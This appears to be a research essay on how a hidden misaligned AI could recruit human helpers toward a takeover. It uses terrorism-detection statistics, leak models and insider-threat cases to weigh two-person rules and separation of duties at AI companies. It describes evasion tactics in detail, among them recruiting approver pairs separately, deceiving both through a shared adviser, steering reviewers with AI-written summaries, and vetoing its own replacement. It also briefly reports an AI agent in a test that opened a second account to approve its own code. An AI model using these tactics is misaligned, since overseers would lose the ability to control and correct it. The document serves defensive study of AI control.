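A hidden AI that relied on a few carefully chosen helpers would need them to go unnoticed. Nobody has data on such helpers, but researchers have counted how often the authorities stop terrorists, who also work in small groups or alone and try to keep their plans secret. In the United States, at least three-quarters of known terrorist plots to kill people failed, mostly because someone stopped them in time. The failure rate would probably be lower for many kinds of AI helper, because terrorists give themselves away in some ways that these helpers would not.

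### Plots by groups and by individuals

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. It included only plots that aimed to kill or injure people or wreck critical infrastructure, and relied on public sources such as news reports and court records. The authorities foiled 68 (79 per cent) before the plotters could act. The plotters went ahead with the other 18, though some of those attacks failed, such as the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009.

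The next table gives numbers for groups of different sizes, reconstructed from the percentages in the study. A lone actor is someone who plans and carries out an attack without belonging to a group that directs it.

| Who was behind the plot | Plots | Foiled | Carried out | Share foiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | 35 | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| Small group | 26 | 23 | 3 | 88% |
| Large group, such as al-Qaeda | 25 | 20 | 5 | 80% |

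Lone actors carried out 29 per cent of their plots and groups only 16 per cent. A person with no accomplices is plausibly harder to catch, but the numbers are small. If lone actors and groups were equally likely to be caught, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in six. The authorities still caught about seven in ten of the lone actors they knew of. Having fewer people did not always help, since large groups carried out a slightly larger share of their plots than small ones, though most attacks by large groups were carried out by a few people acting with a good deal of independence.

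Dahl (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, found 230 unsuccessful terrorist plots and attacks between September 2001 and the end of 2020, compared with 81 attacks that killed somebody. On these figures, about 74 per cent were unsuccessful, but the two counts come from different sources and may not define terrorism in the same way.

The share of attacks foiled is lower in Europe. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which the authorities foiled 20 (44 per cent), three failed and 22 were completed. In 2024 the authorities foiled 19 of 58, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025). Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in 2025, including all nine by jihadists, eight with knives and one with a car. Europol does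 not say how many of the foiled plots involved a single person, so its figures do not show whether lone actors were harder to stop.

The European rate is low largely because of attacks on property. In 2025 the authorities foiled 15 of 24 jihadist plots but none of the 12 attacks by left-wing and anarchist groups, which mostly targeted buildings and vehicles. Strom and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where animal rights and environmental groups carried out more than 135 small attacks on property in the period they studied, and the police prevented none. Adding these to the 86 plots would lower the share foiled from 79 to about 31 per cent. Police put most of their effort into preventing deaths. A helper who rents a building for an AI, or leaves a group of computers running, would attract even less attention than a vandal.

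### What gave the plotters away

Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against Americans from 1987 to 2010. The plotters called off nine of these themselves and bungled 15, and it is unclear from public records why another 24 failed. The authorities stopped the remaining 128, of which 89 were plots inside the United States. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of those 89. Intercepted calls and messages helped in only 11, and a chance encounter with the police in eight.

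In January 2006, a group of men asked an electronics shop in New Jersey to copy a video onto a DVD. The video showed them firing guns. An employee who watched it hesitated overnight, unsure whether it was any of his business, then told his managers and called the police. The FBI hired an informant to befriend the men and later added a second, partly to check on the first. It arrested the group 15 months after the shop visit, when two of them tried to buy machine guns at the first informant's flat. A court convicted five men of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base.

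Purchases usually came to light later in an investigation, as they did here. Strom and colleagues found no plot in which a stockpile of weapons or explosives was the first clue, although searches often found one later. There are exceptions outside the period they studied. In 2011, for example, a chemical supplier reported a suspicious order from a student in Texas, and the FBI arrested him before he could build a bomb.

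### Why lone actors are not as secret as they sound

Lone attackers often reveal their intentions beforehand. In a 2014 paper called *Bombing Alone*, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert used news reports and court documents to study 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. In 82 per cent of cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot, and in 79 per cent they knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, the person had told family or friends about an intention to engage in terrorism-related activity. In a 2018 paper, Schuurman and other colleagues reported that most of the 55 lone actors they studied were poor at keeping secrets and let slip their motives or plans months or even years in advance.

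These figures may make lone actors seem easier to catch than they are. Friends and relatives spoke to reporters and investigators after the event, when an angry remark they had ignored seemed important. Many people make such remarks and never hurt anybody. Those who hear a real threat may also keep quiet out of loyalty or fear. If 64 per cent of lone actors told someone, and half of those actors were then reported to the police, the police would hear about 32 per cent of lone actors this way.

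Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, told nobody about his attacks. He posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people, and the FBI could not find him. He was caught because he demanded that newspapers print his long essay against industrial society. His brother recognised the ideas and the phrasing, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in 1996.

### Grimes's model of how long a secret lasts

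Researchers have also tried to calculate how quickly a secret comes out as more people share it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, could be true. Let *p* be the chance that any one person in on the secret reveals it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and *N* the number of people who share it. The chance that at least one of them reveals it that year, *φ*, has the same form as the chance that a group contains a defector:

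*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes then treats *φ* as a steady rate of leaks. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*)

To estimate *p*, he used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency (NSA), which he took to involve at most 30,000 people over six years; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people over 25 years); and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests (500 people over six years). He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave values of *p* from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year.

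If 1,000 people share a secret for ten years, the chance of exposure at the lowest rate is 4 per cent (*φ* is about 0.0041, so *L* is 1 − e^(−0.041)). At the highest rate it is 89 per cent. The table gives the chance for other numbers of people over the same period.

| People who share the secret | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
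| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |

The model supports the idea that small groups are safer from exposure, but it has serious faults. For groups whose members died over time, the original version showed the chance that the secret had come out rising and then falling, which is impossible because a secret cannot become unexposed. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes accepted that his equation held only when the number of people stayed constant, and published a general version. The correction did not change his conclusions about the conspiracy theories he tested, because those tests assumed constant numbers. He used the corrected equation again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

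Both versions have another fault. Because *φ* is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. The fault makes little difference for small groups.

Grimes's leak rates are less reliable than his algebra. He could use only secrets that came out, which would make his rates too high. But he also deliberately used the largest plausible number of people for each secret, such as the NSA's entire staff, which makes his rates too low. He assumed that a single leak ends a conspiracy, though his own examples suggest otherwise. Doctors published papers about the Tuskegee study for decades while it continued, and an FBI scientist wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the forensic tests before anything changed. Finally, he left out discovery by outsiders, which ends many plots.

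That omission helps to explain why terrorists are caught so much more often than the model predicts. If a plot by five people lasts a year and has an 88 per cent chance of discovery, the rate for small groups in *Building on Clues*, each member would be giving it away at a rate of about 0.42 a year, more than 1,700 times Grimes's highest figure. The officials in his cases mostly had to go on doing their jobs and say nothing, while terrorists have to find accomplices and weapons with the police looking for them. Some of an AI's helpers would be in the officials' position, such as an administrator who knows that a group of computers is running without permission and keeps quiet. Others, such as a person who has to break into a building, would be in a position closer to that of the terrorists.

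### What the plot data leave out

The share of plots that the authorities foil depends on how many plots they never hear about. A plotter who loses interest usually leaves no trace, and Dahl found only nine plots that the plotters had called off. If 50 more plots had been abandoned unnoticed during the years that *Building on Clues* covers, the authorities would have foiled half of all plots instead of 79 per cent.

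Successful terrorist attacks make the news, but a person who successfully helped an AI might leave nothing for anybody to notice. In this respect, AI helpers would be more like spies. A State Department analyst spied for Cuba for 30 years, and until his arrest he would not have appeared in any count of foiled or completed operations. An apparently high detection rate for AI helpers would therefore mean very little without an estimate of how many were never caught.

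Police also helped some plots along. In 2017 a man in Oklahoma tried to blow up a bank with a fake bomb that the FBI had supplied. Some people caught this way might never have found a real bomb. Dahl includes many such operations in his count, after judging in each case whether the person had made a genuine attempt. Defendants often claim entrapment, but American federal courts have rarely dismissed terrorism cases on that ground. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots in *Building on Clues*, the first clue was that the plotter had approached an undercover agent or an informant. Leaving out those 12 would lower the share foiled only from 79 to 76 per cent, but the remaining cases include many plots that informants joined after someone else had reported them.

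Dahl admits that his 2011 study looked only at failed plots, so it could not show whether informants were just as common in plots that succeeded. Studies also define failure differently. Dahl counts the Christmas Day bombing as a failed attack because it killed nobody, while *Building on Clues* counts it as one that the plotter carried out.

Most terrorists want an audience, which is the greatest difference between them and an AI's helpers. Gill and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the lone actors they studied had publicly stated their beliefs before the event. Five of the American plots in Dahl's 2011 study failed partly because the plotters had announced their plans or made threats. An AI in hiding would want to avoid publicity, and so would any helper who expected to keep living a normal life.

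### Which clues would remain

An AI could give each helper a separate task without telling them about the others. The next table lists the kinds of first clues that led to the 68 foiled plots in *Building on Clues*, with a judgment on whether each would still appear in that case.

| First clue | Plots | If people worked singly for an unseen AI |
|---|---|---|
| Links to known suspects or earlier attacks | 17 | Mostly lost, unless payments or messages connect the helpers |
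| Someone who knew of the plot reported it | 12 | Remains if a defector confides in somebody |
| A plotter approached an agent or informant | 12 | Lost for the helpers, but the AI might approach one |
| Police were investigating another crime | 12 | Remains if the helper breaks the law |
| Suspicious behaviour | 10 | Remains if the task looks odd |
| Threats or appeals online | 5 | Lost |

Half of the 68 foiled plots came to light through links to other suspects, an approach to an agent or informant, or something the plotter had posted or threatened. Without these clues, and with nothing to replace them, the authorities would have foiled only 40 per cent of all 86 plots. That estimate is pessimistic, because they would probably have found some of the plots in another way.

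The remaining clues would differ between defectors and unwitting helpers. A defector has a frightening secret and might tell someone close to them, as most of Gill's lone actors did. An unwitting helper has no reason to hide an odd but well-paid job and might tell everyone about it, but the people who heard would have little reason to call the police.

The AI would also leave records, such as its payments and the messages on its servers, and anyone who found them might be able to identify all of its helpers at once. Companies that run AI systems, sell computing power or process payments might therefore be better placed than the police to notice such an operation, while a neighbour or relative would see only a small part of it.

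### What AI-assisted monitoring adds

Defenders could use AI to search for helpers, but the more people they search, the more innocent people they would wrongly flag. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 100 million adults are working for a misaligned AI, and a monitoring program flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 helpers and about 100,000 innocent people, so defenders would have to investigate about 111 innocent people for every helper they found. If the same program monitored 5,000 employees of an AI company, it would wrongly flag about five. Monitoring is therefore much more practical for people with important access than for the general public.

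AI could also help investigators use the information they already have. Strom and colleagues found signs that could have exposed seven of the 18 plots that went ahead. In four of these, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials dropped the clue or did not pass it to the right agency. The researchers also interviewed 20 people who collected or analysed reports of suspicious activity. No organisation regularly used a rating scheme for the reports, and local officers complained that they rarely learned what happened to theirs. An AI could read every report, compare it with others and remind somebody to follow it up.

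Finding information faster would not be enough if people then misjudged it. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot dead 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, the FBI had seen his emails to a radical cleric and decided they were for a research paper. Strom and colleagues found only three foiled plots in which linking scattered records triggered the full investigation, though they note public sources probably understate the role of intelligence agencies. Europol describes a more recent case in Belgium, where two young men's internet searches about making explosives led to their detection in September 2025.

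Monitoring could also reduce the number of tips. *Building on Clues* found that about 40 per cent of the foiled plots it studied came to light through the public or informants, and it warns that profiling people by race, religion or ideology damages the trust that such tips depend on. Monitoring systems that shared the misaligned AI's goals would not help, which is a reason to get them from an independent developer.

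### When one success would be enough

A country can survive a fifth of terrorist plots going ahead, because each attack leaves the government in place. A takeover would be different if a single undetected act, such as giving an AI permanent control of an army's weapons, could decide it. The authorities might arrest the person responsible afterwards, as they do with many lone attackers, but that would not undo the takeover.

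Suppose an AI keeps trying, with a new helper each time, until it succeeds or somebody stops it. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt escapes detection and works. Otherwise the authorities catch the helper, and *r* is the chance that they can then trace and stop the AI. The AI's chance of eventually succeeding is:

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

If the authorities catch 80 per cent of helpers and trace the AI from one in ten of those, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 71 per cent. The table shows other combinations.

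| Share of helpers caught | AI traced from 1 in 10 | AI traced from half | AI always traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 95% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 99% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

If 80 per cent of helpers are caught, tracing the AI from half of those caught instead of a tenth would reduce its chance of success about as much as catching 95 per cent and still tracing it from a tenth. That is a reason to treat an unexplained arrest as a possible lead to something larger, even when the offence is small. The model assumes that the AI can always find another helper and that people learn nothing from each attempt. If the AI had few suitable people to choose from, or if organisations tightened their controls after every arrest, its chances would be lower than those in the table.

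An 80 per cent detection rate would be a much stronger defence if no single act could decide the outcome. If the AI needed five helpers with different jobs, had only one candidate for each job, and the authorities caught each helper independently at that rate, its chance of success would be 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000.

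## Two-person rules and separation of duties

Organisations can require two people for sensitive tasks so that one secret helper is not enough. Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must act together to take a sensitive step. Separation of duties divides a task so that no single person can complete it alone. For example, one bank clerk enters a payment and another releases it. Both rules rest on the assumption, stated in the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, that two or more people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone.

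### How the rules work

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with an American nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must understand the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. The U.S. Air Force considers it a violation for someone alone in a restricted area to have even the opportunity to tamper with a weapon. In missile silos, launch officers must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

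The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone with access to secrets about how to detonate a weapon without authority from serving on a team that could get near one. Such a person might be able to do something dangerous that their partner would not recognise. The instruction also requires protection against unauthorised digital and physical access. But it states that the president alone has the authority to use nuclear weapons, so the two-person rule guards against misuse by either officer but not by the president.

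The American standards agency NIST includes both two-person approval and separation of duties in its catalogue of security controls for computer systems. Its control on dual authorisation, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve chosen commands, and advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Under the control on separation of duties, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the staff who decide who gets access should not also run the audits.

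For payments and software, the usual principle is that nobody approves their own work. CMS, the agency that runs America's Medicare programme, advises that a user who enters transactions should not also approve all of them, and that programmers should not write, test and approve the same change. Many software companies require a second programmer to review each change. Some also stop developers from deploying their own code, a practice that P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties* recommends for contractors.

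### The National Security Agency after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator, gave journalists a large collection of its secrets in 2013. The agency had about 1,000 system administrators at the time, according to The Washington Times (2013). Its director, Keith Alexander, announced that an administrator could now access or move key information only with another administrator present. CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA* reports that Alexander had some 15,000 sites to fix, and that some had only one administrator.

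The NSA was slow to put two-person access fully into effect. In June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 security measures it had begun after the leak. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the measures at four sites and found that the NSA had only partly implemented two-person access. The auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the sites. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) and Defense One (2019) report that the NSA's own inspector general was still criticising the agency over the rule in those years. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2020) described a problem with two-person access at an overseas site, which the site corrected within months.

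None of these audits includes a finding that anyone exploited the gaps. But the NSA had an obvious reason to hurry, a large budget and orders from its director, and it still took years to apply a simple rule. An AI company that announces such a rule could also take years to apply it, and without outside auditors nobody outside the company would know.

### The arithmetic of two defectors

Suppose each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of defecting. If two people decide independently, the chance that both defect is one in 100 million.

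Independence is a generous assumption, because a defector can try to persuade their partner. If *p* is the chance that the first person defects and *c* is the chance that the second then goes along, the chance that the pair fails is:

*p* × *c*

With *c* at one in ten, the chance is one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the chance for two independent people. It roughly doubles if either person could start the conversation. The table shows what this means for an organisation in which any one of 1,000 people or pairs could do the damage.

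| Who controls the step | Chance that one post fails | Chance that at least one of 1,000 posts fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Two people who decide independently | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% |
| Two people, and the first can win over the second one time in ten | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Two people, and either can win over the other one time in ten | 1 in 50,000 | 2% |

The rule still cuts the risk by a factor of five to ten in the last two rows, but independence would cut it by a factor of nearly 10,000. An organisation might get a similar improvement to the rule's by giving fewer people access. With 100 people working alone instead of 1,000, the chance of at least one defector would fall from 9.5 to 1 per cent. ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reports that Alexander also planned to do this at the NSA, by replacing about nine in ten system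 administrators with automation.

A defector also takes a risk by asking a colleague to help. If one colleague in ten would agree, and half of those who refuse would report the approach, the defector is 4.5 times as likely to be reported as to find an accomplice. The two-person rule may prevent more betrayals by deterring would-be defectors from asking than by physically stopping them.

An outside recruiter removes much of that protection by approaching both people separately. Neither has to trust the other, and the recruiter can look for pairs who share a weakness. Suppose that in one pair in 1,000, both members have the same grievance and each has a one in ten chance of accepting the recruiter's offer, and nobody else would accept. The average person still has a one in 10,000 chance of defecting, but both members accept in one pair in 100,000. That is as often as when a defector persuades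 a colleague, even though these two never discuss it.

An AI would be well placed to recruit in this way if both people used it every day. It might instead deceive them. If two officers each had a 30 per cent chance of seeing through a false report, and judged it independently, the report would fool both 49 per cent of the time. If they relied on the same screen and the same adviser, it might fool both nearly 70 per cent of the time, almost as often as it would fool one officer alone.

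Rotating partners, as NIST advises, makes collusion harder to arrange but does not stop colluders who can wait to be paired. If 50 staff work in random pairs and two of them are colluding, those two have a one in 49 chance of working together on any shift. Over 250 shifts, they have a more than 99 per cent chance of being paired at least once. Rotation works better for tasks that people must do at a particular time.

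### When both people fail

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations that trusted their staff too much. In a survey it cites, most nuclear security experts thought a single insider was a highly credible threat. None thought the same of several insiders working together, and only a few thought that threat even somewhat credible. Yet about 10 per cent of the cases in one database of insider crimes were conspiracies. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, perhaps enough for a bomb.

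The 10 per cent measures something different from *c*, which was assumed above to be one in ten. It doesn't show how many people refused to join, and a thief who can manage alone has no reason to ask anybody. Where organisations divide up duties, conspiracies should make up a larger share of the remaining crimes. Surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, based on cases its members have investigated, regularly find that about half of workplace frauds involve more than one person, though some of those people are outsiders, such as suppliers.

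Coercion can defeat a two-person rule even if both people are loyal, because the same threat can work on both. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves held both managers' families hostage and forced the two men to help. A court later acquitted an employee whom prosecutors had accused of taking part willingly.

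Requiring two accounts does not ensure that two people are using them. In 2016, thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment orders. SWIFT, the network that carried the orders, said that attackers had obtained valid credentials for creating and approving payments at its customers. In the AISI test in which a maintainer refused a malicious change, the AI agent had opened a second account to vouch for its own code.

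Adding people can also make a system less secure. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan described three ways this could happen when nuclear sites add guards. One failure can disable every layer at once, as when a new guard is himself the threat. People may shirk because each assumes that somebody else is checking. Managers may take more risks because they feel protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

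Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxed because the other was there, and missed 40 per cent, together they would miss 16 per cent, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

Bunn defended larger guard forces in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. He accepted some evidence, including interviews with guards, of harmful side effects at American plants after regulators ordered more security in response to the attacks of September 2001. But he thought this showed only that managers should choose the number of guards carefully, not that more guards brought no substantial benefit. A two-person rule is safer than simply hiring more guards, because under the rule a new guard can do harm only together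 with somebody else. If any guard can betray a site alone, each new one adds a possible traitor, and guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite.

Other failures begin when people don't follow the rules. Bunn and Sagan describe guards who switched off detectors because they were tired of checking false alarms, and a contractor that told guards weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. A two-person rule protects against a defector only if the other person is willing to speak up, and colleagues often notice trouble and say nothing. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 per cent had already caused concern among supervisors or colleagues, and their organisations had ignored the signs.

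### Access to the models at AI companies

The most valuable thing a single insider at an AI company could take is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers could use to run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND describe 38 ways an attacker could steal weights and define five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. They urge companies to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and set up programmes against insider threats.

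OpenAI said in 2024 that its staff needed approval from several people to access storage containing model weights. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives staff time to notice a theft even if both approvers have agreed to it.

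Anthropic's policy at that time, however, excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats that those controls had to withstand. This is an honest limit, since two people who understand a system well and work together are very hard to stop. But such insiders would also be the most useful allies for a misaligned AI.

Protecting weights from theft solves only part of the problem, because an AI already running on the company's computers does not need anybody to steal a copy. To prevent the unmonitored "rogue deployment" that Greenblatt describes, the company would have to require two approvals for any change to the monitoring, to the permissions of AI agents or to how the next model is trained. These changes are far more common than requests to copy weights, and companies are increasingly using AI to make them.

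### When one of the approvers is an AI

An AI reviewer does not get tired, cannot be threatened through its family and can read every line of a proposed change. If it is trustworthy, it could be a better second approver than most people. But its copies would probably be either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy.

Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs of approvers, each made up of one person and one copy of the same AI. If the AI is loyal, it blocks every harmful request, and the company is much safer than it would be with two people in each pair. If the AI is misaligned, all 1,000 copies approve, and the company's safety depends on 1,000 people acting alone. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defecting, the chance that at least one does is 9.5 per cent. The AI might also try to win people over, and if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding with each person, the chance that at least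 one pair failed would be about 63 per cent. A company might conclude from years of good results that the AI made its approvals safer, even though all of those results came from the case in which the AI was loyal.

Using two AIs helps only if they are different enough to fail separately, so two copies of one model are effectively a single approver. A model from another developer is better, though Christiano worries that similar training could teach many systems the same bad lesson. By the same logic as the NIST rule about audits, an AI that grants access should not also keep or read the records of who used it.

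A person who approves whatever an AI recommends provides even less protection, because the company thinks it has two approvers when it has one. Suppose an AI proposes 200 changes a day and one employee spends eight hours approving them, or 2.4 minutes on each. If the employee has time to examine only one in 20 properly, a single harmful change gets through 95 per cent of the time. Twenty harmful changes would all get through only 36 per cent of the time, so an AI that needed many of them would run a real risk of being caught. But this assumes that the employee chooses which changes to examine. If the AI writes the summaries and marks the changes that deserve attention, it can steer the employee away from the harmful ones.

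Long streams of harmless requests make this worse. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but the site's new alarm system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and Bunn and Sagan report that the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

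It would be safer to let an AI veto requests without counting its approval as one of the two required. Two people would still have to agree, and an aligned AI could catch problems they missed. A misaligned AI could do less harm by vetoing requests than by approving them, although it might use its veto to obstruct its own replacement.

A company should not need two approvals to switch an AI off, because either approver could then block the shutdown. Suppose each of two managers has a one in 100 chance of refusing to order a shutdown, perhaps because the AI has persuaded them that it is harmless. If both must agree, the shutdown fails about 2 per cent of the time. If either can order it, and they decide independently, it fails only 0.01 per cent of the time. NIST tells organisations to consider the danger of requiring dual authorisation when public safety demands an immediate response. *USAF,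 Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, from The President and the Bomb, allows exceptions to the Air Force's rule in an emergency but specifies that war exercises do not count as emergencies. An AI that can make people believe there is an emergency could exploit any such exception.

### The roles that the rules protect

Two-person rules suit steps that are rare, dangerous and easy to recognise, but much of the help an AI might use in a takeover does not fit that description.

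| What the AI wants | Does a two-person rule help? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a model outside the company | Yes | An AI that already runs inside does not need one |
| A hidden goal in the next model | Partly | AI may write the change and also review it |
| An unauthorised weapon launch | Yes | A leader who can lawfully order the launch |
| Money from a bank or company | Yes | Money that the AI earns itself |
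| A lease or rented servers | Rarely | One person can usually sign for a small company |
| Repairs and construction | No | The work is legal and useful to any owner |
| Public support and political cover | No | Nobody needs permission to campaign or vote |

The rules are weakest against people who can change them. A chief executive who can appoint both approvers, or exempt himself, can in effect act alone. Forethought recommends limits on executives' access, and a board or an outside auditor could enforce them, but somebody would have to be able to refuse the chief executive without losing their job.

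Larger groups may not solve the problem either. In *AI 2027*, the six committee members who vote to keep using Agent-4 have all received the same persuasive advice from an AI and all fear the same rival. Requiring more signatures would help only if some signers had their own sources of information.

Two-person rules and separation of duties would do little to stop a misaligned AI from using ordinary labour, because the work itself is not forbidden. A technician replaces a failed chip in the same way whether a company or the AI controls the servers, so a colleague who watched every step would see nothing to report. Putting two people at every post in a power station would double the staff without making the AI's job any harder.
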